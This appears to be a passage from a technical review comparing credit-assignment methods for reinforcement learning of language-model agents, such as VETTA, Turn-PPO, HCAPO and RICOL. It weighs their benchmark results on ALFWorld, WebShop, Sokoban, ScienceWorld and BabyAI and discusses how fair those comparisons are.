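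According to Chen and colleagues, the likely cause is that this version of PPO copies the final reward to the end of every response and calculates credit separately within each one. When the shopping agent opens the wrong item, its chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but the credit for that click doesn't reflect the drop. The value function still reduces noise, but it can't pass information from one turn to the next.

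Chen and colleagues tested two versions that connect the turns. The first still calculates credit for every token, but continues the calculation from the end of one response to the start of the next. With the 7B model, it reached 74.8% on WebShop, 6.1 points above the copied PPO result and about level with GiGPO in the same table. It was less successful on ALFWorld, where it did worse than the copied PPO result on tasks that involve cleaning an object or moving two objects.

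The second version, Turn-PPO (2025), treats each response as one action with one value prediction and one advantage. A 15-turn shopping attempt then has 15 steps instead of thousands, so $\lambda$ can be moderately below 1 without erasing the final reward. Turn-PPO reached 94.3% on ALFWorld with the 7B model, 13.9 points above the copied PPO and 2.9 above HCAPO without smoothing.

VETTA's value function combines both kinds of credit. With the 7B model, VETTA beats HCAPO by 4.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.2 on WebShop, whereas the copied PPO trailed HCAPO by 11.0 and 5.1. A better value function therefore removes the whole gap to HCAPO. VETTA still trails the newer methods, GraphHCA and RELACE, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on ALFWorld and by more than six on WebShop, but this gap is smaller than the variation in GiGPO's scores.

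VETTA's results depend heavily on the weight $\alpha$ of its token-level adjustment. The following success rates are for the 1.5B model:

| Benchmark | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.9 | 89.1 | 79.8 |
| WebShop | 59.7 | 65.7 | 73.8 |

VETTA's main results use the best of the three values of $\alpha$ for each benchmark. With $\alpha = 1$ on both benchmarks, VETTA would have scored 7.7 points below GiGPO on WebShop. HCAPO, by contrast, kept its own settings the same on all benchmarks. VETTA's standard deviations come from testing one trained agent three times, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

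The design of a value function can affect results more than the choice between a value function and a hindsight critic. In single tests of the 1.5B model on WebShop, VETTA reached 72.8% with both kinds of credit, but 55.0% when the two were simply added without centring the token-level part. With a critic that learned and supplied only token-level credit, the agent reached 44.8%.

### Sokoban and ScienceWorld

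Chen and colleagues trained all the baselines themselves on two other benchmarks, using 128 attempts per update for each method. In Sokoban, the agent sees an image of a six-by-six board and has to push a box onto a target, and some pushes can't be undone. In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out 30 types of science task through text commands. The Sokoban agents used a 3B vision-language model, and the ScienceWorld agents used the 7B text model.

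| Method | Sokoban, reward for success only | Sokoban, extra rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO, tokens connected across turns | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Turn-PPO beat GiGPO by 10 to 31 points, the clearest evidence here that a trained value function can do better than counting. ScienceWorld has 1,819 test tasks, so chance in testing can't explain a lead that large, though retraining the agents might change it. The value functions also learned from 128 different tasks per update, while GRPO and GiGPO used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks.

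This comparison did not include a hindsight critic. Zhu and colleagues trained the same vision-language model on six-by-six Sokoban with GraphHCA and reached 84.0%, close to VETTA's 84.9%. But GRPO, rewarded only for success, scored 71.1% in their experiments and 28.7% in those by Chen and colleagues. Because these baselines differ so much, the similar final scores don't show that the methods are equally good.

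GraphHCA also has features of both hindsight critics and value functions, since it computes its hindsight ratios from an estimate of the policy's value function. Its good results suggest that estimating this function accurately helps, whether or not a critic reads the outcome. On ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, GraphHCA's step credit alone reached 92.5%, compared with 71.1% for GRPO and 95.7% for the two combined.

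### RICL and the number of attempts

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* directly compares how accurately methods assign credit. In the corridor test described earlier, RICL with about 10 attempts was as accurate as averaging rewards over about 1,000 attempts. The researchers measured error by turning each method's estimates into an improved policy and computing its KL divergence from the policy that the true advantages would give. RICL's error also varied less across eight trials.

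This 100-fold saving is relative to raw averages, not to a trained value function. A value function also learns from rewards, but it can apply what it learns in one position to similar ones, so it might need far fewer than 1,000 attempts. The experiment doesn't show how many it would need.

A second experiment, on four kinds of BabyAI task such as going to an object or opening a door, did include trained value functions. PPO with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and a value function of the same size needed about 20,000 environment steps on most tasks. RICOL, the full training method built on RICL, needed about a tenth as many. PPO with two small networks trained from scratch needed roughly 100,000 to a million steps.

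However, the comparison changes more than the critic. RICOL trained a Llama model instead of Qwen, and GPT-4o mini wrote feedback for every state the agent visited. That feedback added knowledge that PPO training lacked, and counting environment steps leaves out the computation needed to write it. GPT-4o mini succeeded on no more than 40% of the tasks in any category, and the trained agents did better, so they didn't simply copy its behaviour. RICOL also switched to ordinary environment rewards in a second stage of training.

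Another test in the paper suggests that hindsight feedback can be useful even when it is often wrong. The researchers replaced the written feedback with a statement of whether to keep or change each action, and reversed some of these statements at random. RICOL still learned well when only 70% were right. A language model grader with 70% accuracy might do worse, because its misjudgments would be consistent and random errors are easier to average out.

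### How far the comparisons are fair

Zhang audits how studies of 42 credit-assignment methods report their results, checking the choice of baseline, whether competing methods had equal budgets, and whether the studies report uncertainty and overhead. Zhang doesn't rank the methods, because their models, tasks and budgets differ. The audit also can't establish how common each practice is in the field, because the 42 methods aren't a random sample.

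The main studies above generally match the number of attempts per update, but not the total computation. RELACE's training curves run for 200 steps, while Tan and colleagues trained HCAPO for 150, so RELACE may also have had more training. Tan and colleagues report variation across three seeds, as do Zhu and colleagues, but the variation reported in the VETTA study is mostly across repeated tests of the same agent.

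These results also may not hold on longer tasks. In the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments, the agent's prompt usually contains only its two most recent steps. On software tasks, where different attempts may never reach the same state, GiGPO and GraphHCA would lose most of their step credit. HCAPO and trained value functions don't need repeated states, but they would have to judge much longer and more complicated histories.

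None of these experiments compares a hindsight critic with a modern privileged value function on long software or terminal tasks. The terminal study by Wei and colleagues included no hindsight critic, and neither critic compared in SWEET-RL took the later turns as input.
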